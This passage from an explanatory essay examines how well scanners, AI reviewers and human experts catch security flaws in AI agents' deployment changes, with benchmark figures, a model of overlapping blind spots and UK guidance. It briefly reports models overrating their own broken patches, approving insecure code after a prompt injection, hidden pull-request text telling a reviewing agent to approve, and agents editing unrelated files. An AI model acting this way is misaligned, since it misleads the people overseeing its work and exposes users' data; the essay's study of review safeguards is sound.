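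CodeRabbit did much worse when the flaw was something missing:

| Kind of flaw | Pull requests | Blocked | Named the real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code is present | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| A needed protection is missing | 14 | 9 | 3 |

It also named none of the seven flaws that a reviewer could confirm only by reading files outside the pull request. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for deployment changes. In the bookshop example, a reviewer has to read the Python program to learn that the order service doesn't need the backups, because the Terraform file doesn't show this. CodeQL, an ordinary scanner, had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 cases and found none of the real flaws.

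Chen and colleagues also built their own reviewer, PRGuard, which first proposes a possible vulnerability and then searches the repository for evidence. Running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro, it correctly diagnosed 22 of the 31 flaws, compared with CodeRabbit's 16. The test favoured PRGuard, because another version of it had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. On the other 19, the paper's figures work out to 12 correct diagnoses for each tool.

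CodeRabbit blocked none of the six safe pull requests it reviewed, but six is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. PRGuard blocked 4 or 5 of 50, depending on the model. Because most pull requests are safe, even a false-alarm rate of 8 percent can mean that most blocks are unjustified. If 5 in every 1,000 pull requests had a serious flaw, PRGuard with DeepSeek would catch about 4 of the 5, based on the 49 of 63 flawed changes it blocked in its main test. It would also block about 80 of the 995 safe ones, so only about one block in 21 would be justified. The real ratio may be better, because the safe examples in the test were all security fixes, and ordinary changes might cause fewer false alarms.

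Too many false alarms can end a review process. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the open-source project curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of genuine reports below 5 percent.

### Whether a model misses its own mistakes

A model can often find flaws in code it has just written. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models 89 pieces of their own code, each with a flaw that the researchers had proved mathematically. The models recognised 70 (79 percent). However, all 89 were flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100 percent.

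*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models translate programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then asked them whether the new program still behaved the same. On average, the models caught about 68 percent of their own accidental changes, but one model caught all of them and another caught none. Some models correctly explained that division works differently in Python 2 and Python 3, and then concluded that the program's behaviour hadn't changed.

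A model may review its own code less accurately in the conversation where it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely their own software patches were to work. In a fresh conversation, the models rated a working patch above a broken one about 99 percent of the time. In the original conversation, this fell to between 89 and 92 percent, mainly because they overrated the broken patches. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve insecure code that it had written after a prompt injection.

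The bias came from the code's position in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and longer reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias. Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution, because the code then appears as something to inspect rather than as the model's own last answer.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found much less benefit from a fresh conversation alone. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation, all written by one Claude model. A score combining errors found and false alarms avoided was 28.6 percent in a fresh conversation and 27.1 percent in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

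Adding a different model helped more. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, so part of the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A small, cheap outside model was no better than Claude reviewing itself. Song couldn't verify some of the records for Claude's reviews, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

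### What happens when several checks miss the same flaw

If each check misses flaws independently of the others, the number that gets through all of them is:

flaws remaining = flaws introduced × miss rate of check 1 × miss rate of check 2 × …

Suppose agents introduce 100 flaws in a year, and the configuration scanner misses 50 percent of them, the AI reviewer 40 percent and the human reviewer 50 percent. These rates are made up, but they aren't far from some of the measured ones. At these rates, 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 flaws would get past all three checks.

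Ten out of 100 would be a good result for three mediocre checks, but the calculation is too optimistic if they have blind spots in common. Suppose that 20 of the 100 flaws resemble the access to the backups, which looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what the backups contain, and that all three checks miss every one of them. To keep the overall miss rates the same, the checks must do better on the other 80:

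| Check | Misses among the 20 | Misses among the other 80 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration scanner | 20 | 30 (37.5%) | 50 |
| AI reviewer | 20 | 20 (25%) | 40 |
| Human reviewer | 20 | 30 (37.5%) | 50 |

Of the other 80 flaws, about 3 now get through (80 × 0.375 × 0.25 × 0.375 ≈ 2.8). All of the first 20 also get through, for a total of about 23. Each check is as good as before, but more than twice as many flaws get through.

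The formula is still correct if each miss rate is measured only on the flaws that reach that check. In this example, the human reviewer misses half of all flaws but 83 percent of those that the scanner and the AI reviewer let through. A company that tests its reviewers on a typical mix of flaws would therefore overestimate how many flaws they catch at the end of the pipeline.

A fourth check doesn't help much if it has the same blind spot as the first three. If it also missed half of all flaws, in the same pattern as the others, it would reduce the number of missed flaws only from about 23 to 21. A person who knows what is in the backups could catch many more, even if they were worse than the scanner at everything else.

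Checks can overlap so much that running several adds almost nothing. For example, Blain and Noiseux ran six scanning tools on 90 flaws they had proved to exist, and the tools together missed 88. Most of the flaws were arithmetic errors in C programs, so the result doesn't apply to Terraform files. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool found the flaws. Models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites research on multiple-choice tests which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

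Adding more reviewers doesn't make them independent either. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to argue against the finding, all wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a certain flaw. A single practical test showed that they were wrong, probably because running the code is a different kind of check from reading it.

### What an expert should ask

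The expert's main job is to supply facts missing from the other checks. For the bookshop's pull request, that means asking what the access is for, who gets it and what could go wrong during the change.

**Is this access needed?** The reviewer can ask which line of the program reads the backups. If nobody can point to one, the reviewer should have the permission removed. An agent can search for the line, but the reviewer should check its answer, because "the service may need this for recovery" sounds reasonable and could justify almost any permission. The same question applies to `write-all`, since a job that only deploys the order service doesn't need to edit the repository.

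**Who can reach this resource?** The reviewer has to check the bucket's own settings and follow access from one system to the next. If the order service can read the backups, so can an attacker who finds a flaw in the order page, or anyone who can change the service's code, including a new developer who has no access to the customer database. Some of the information the reviewer needs, such as who has the password to an old administrator account, may not be in any file.

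**What happens if the change fails?** Terraform can't alter some settings on an existing resource, so when one of them changes, it deletes the resource and creates a new one. A harmless-looking edit to the database's settings can therefore produce a preview that ends with "1 to destroy". Replacing the bucket of cover images might mean an hour of uploading, but replacing the order database could lose every order since the last backup. The disputed disruption at Amazon may have involved this kind of replacement. The reviewer should know how to undo the change, whether anyone has ever restored a backup successfully, and who will be available if the deployment fails.

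Terraform has a setting called `prevent_destroy` that makes it refuse any plan that would delete a particular resource. This turns one of the expert's questions into an automatic check. It doesn't help if the agent removes the resource's whole block from the file, because the setting is in that block.

The reviewer should also ask why the pull request changes each file. Agents often edit files that have nothing to do with the request, and reviewers checking whether the new feature works tend to skip those edits. OWASP calls this "the most common review failure mode in agentic coding", although it gives no figures. It advises reviewing every changed file instead of relying on the agent's summary. For the price lists, the reviewer might ask why the deployment workflow had to change, and so find `write-all`.

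Working through these questions takes longer than approving a change because its automated checks passed, and it requires someone who knows the system. If the only person at the bookshop who does is on holiday, another developer can still ask the questions, but may not be able to tell whether a plausible answer is correct.

### What official guidance recommends

Most official guidance recommends both automated checks and human review, but differs on which to emphasise. Defra's *Security*, a page for software teams at the UK's environment department, applies the same standards to AI-written code as to any other code. It requires secret scanning and static analysis, and tells teams to check every dependency. It also calls for human review of AI-generated code, with a second reviewer for "security-critical paths", but doesn't list those paths.

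OWASP says workflow files, Dockerfiles and build scripts need extra scrutiny because they run automatically with high privileges. It advises giving agents short-lived credentials limited to the current task, and warns against treating an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute for a person's.

Defra also wants a person to approve anything an AI system does that writes to a database, runs a command or merges code. Taken literally, this means approving every command a coding agent runs, and people who face dozens of requests an hour soon stop reading them. It seems more sensible to let the agent run freely in a container without live credentials, and require approval only for commands that can affect a real system.

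The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne told the security industry in March 2026 to treat AI coding as an opportunity, provided that safeguards develop quickly. The Record lists the agency's recommendations as including secure code by default, checks on model integrity, and more automated review and testing. SC Magazine UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate vulnerabilities, says NCSC head* adds AI audits of all code and fixed limits on what the code can do. These limits are valuable because they work even if every reviewer misses a flaw.

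To make AI's work traceable, the UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes, for example with "[AI-assisted]" in the commit message, and to be able to show how somebody reviewed them. Marking changes this way would make AI-related flaws much easier to count than they are today.

Older guidance for Kubernetes files applies whether a person or an AI wrote the files. Krieger and colleagues compared eight sets of recommendations, including one from two US agencies, the NSA and CISA, and one from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They found 190 different recommendations and only one contradiction, between two checklists from the Kubernetes project itself. One recommends setting a container's memory limit no higher than the amount it requests, and the other no lower. Kubernetes rejects a limit below the request, so the second is the one to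 follow.

### Whether review can keep up

One objection to expert review is that there is too much code for people to check. GitHub's monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite. Many of the changes that agents make to deployment files already merge without any visible review.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that agents should take over inspecting code. It suggests using several agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree before a merge. The paper accepts that a model may overlook the same flaws it tends to write, and recommends specialised security models for the final approval. It also warns that a pull request can contain hidden text instructing the reviewing agent to approve it.

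Several agents would probably read a thousand lines of application code better than a tired person. They would do less well with the bookshop's backups unless somebody had written down what the backups contain and who may read them. Writing such things down lets the agents or a policy tool check them, but somebody with authority still has to decide who should have access.

The usual reply to the objection is to send only the risky changes to an expert. Suppose a company has 1,000 pull requests a week and an expert needs 15 minutes to review each. Reviewing everything would take 250 hours, more than six people working full time. Ghaleb found that about 7 percent of agents' pull requests changed a pipeline file. If Dockerfiles, manifests and Terraform files raise the share to 10 percent, reviewing only those changes would take 25 hours, which one person could manage. The 15 minutes and the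 10 percent are guesses, but the time saved would be large even if both were somewhat too low.

Routing doesn't solve the problem permanently. If the company's pull requests doubled every four months, as GitHub's commits recently did, the expert would be back at 250 hours in a little over a year. Few companies will grow that fast for that long, but the share of changes that needs an expert still has to keep shrinking. Each answer the team turns into a policy rule helps reduce that share.

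AI can also sort the scanners' warnings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this at a company, and the best method judged 93 to 94 percent of the warnings correctly. The paper estimates that such tools could replace at least one round of manual checking. They can't find anything the scanner missed, though, and dismissing a warning about a real problem may expose a database, which is worse than the few minutes wasted by keeping a false alarm.

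The routing rule should depend on facts that the agent can't easily choose, such as which files changed and which resources Terraform plans to create or delete, rather than on the change's title or the agent's own estimate of the risk. The expert should also read a few randomly chosen changes from the other 90 percent each month, because serious flaws in those would mean the rule is too narrow.

*The VibeSec Reckoning* argues that human judgement is essential but shouldn't be the only control. It recommends giving agents security rules from the first prompt and then checking their output automatically. That seems right, and it suggests that when the experts fall behind, the bookshop can keep releasing ordinary changes to its order page while changes to permissions, networks and databases wait for review. Some features would arrive a few days late, but that matters much less than publishing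 the customer database.
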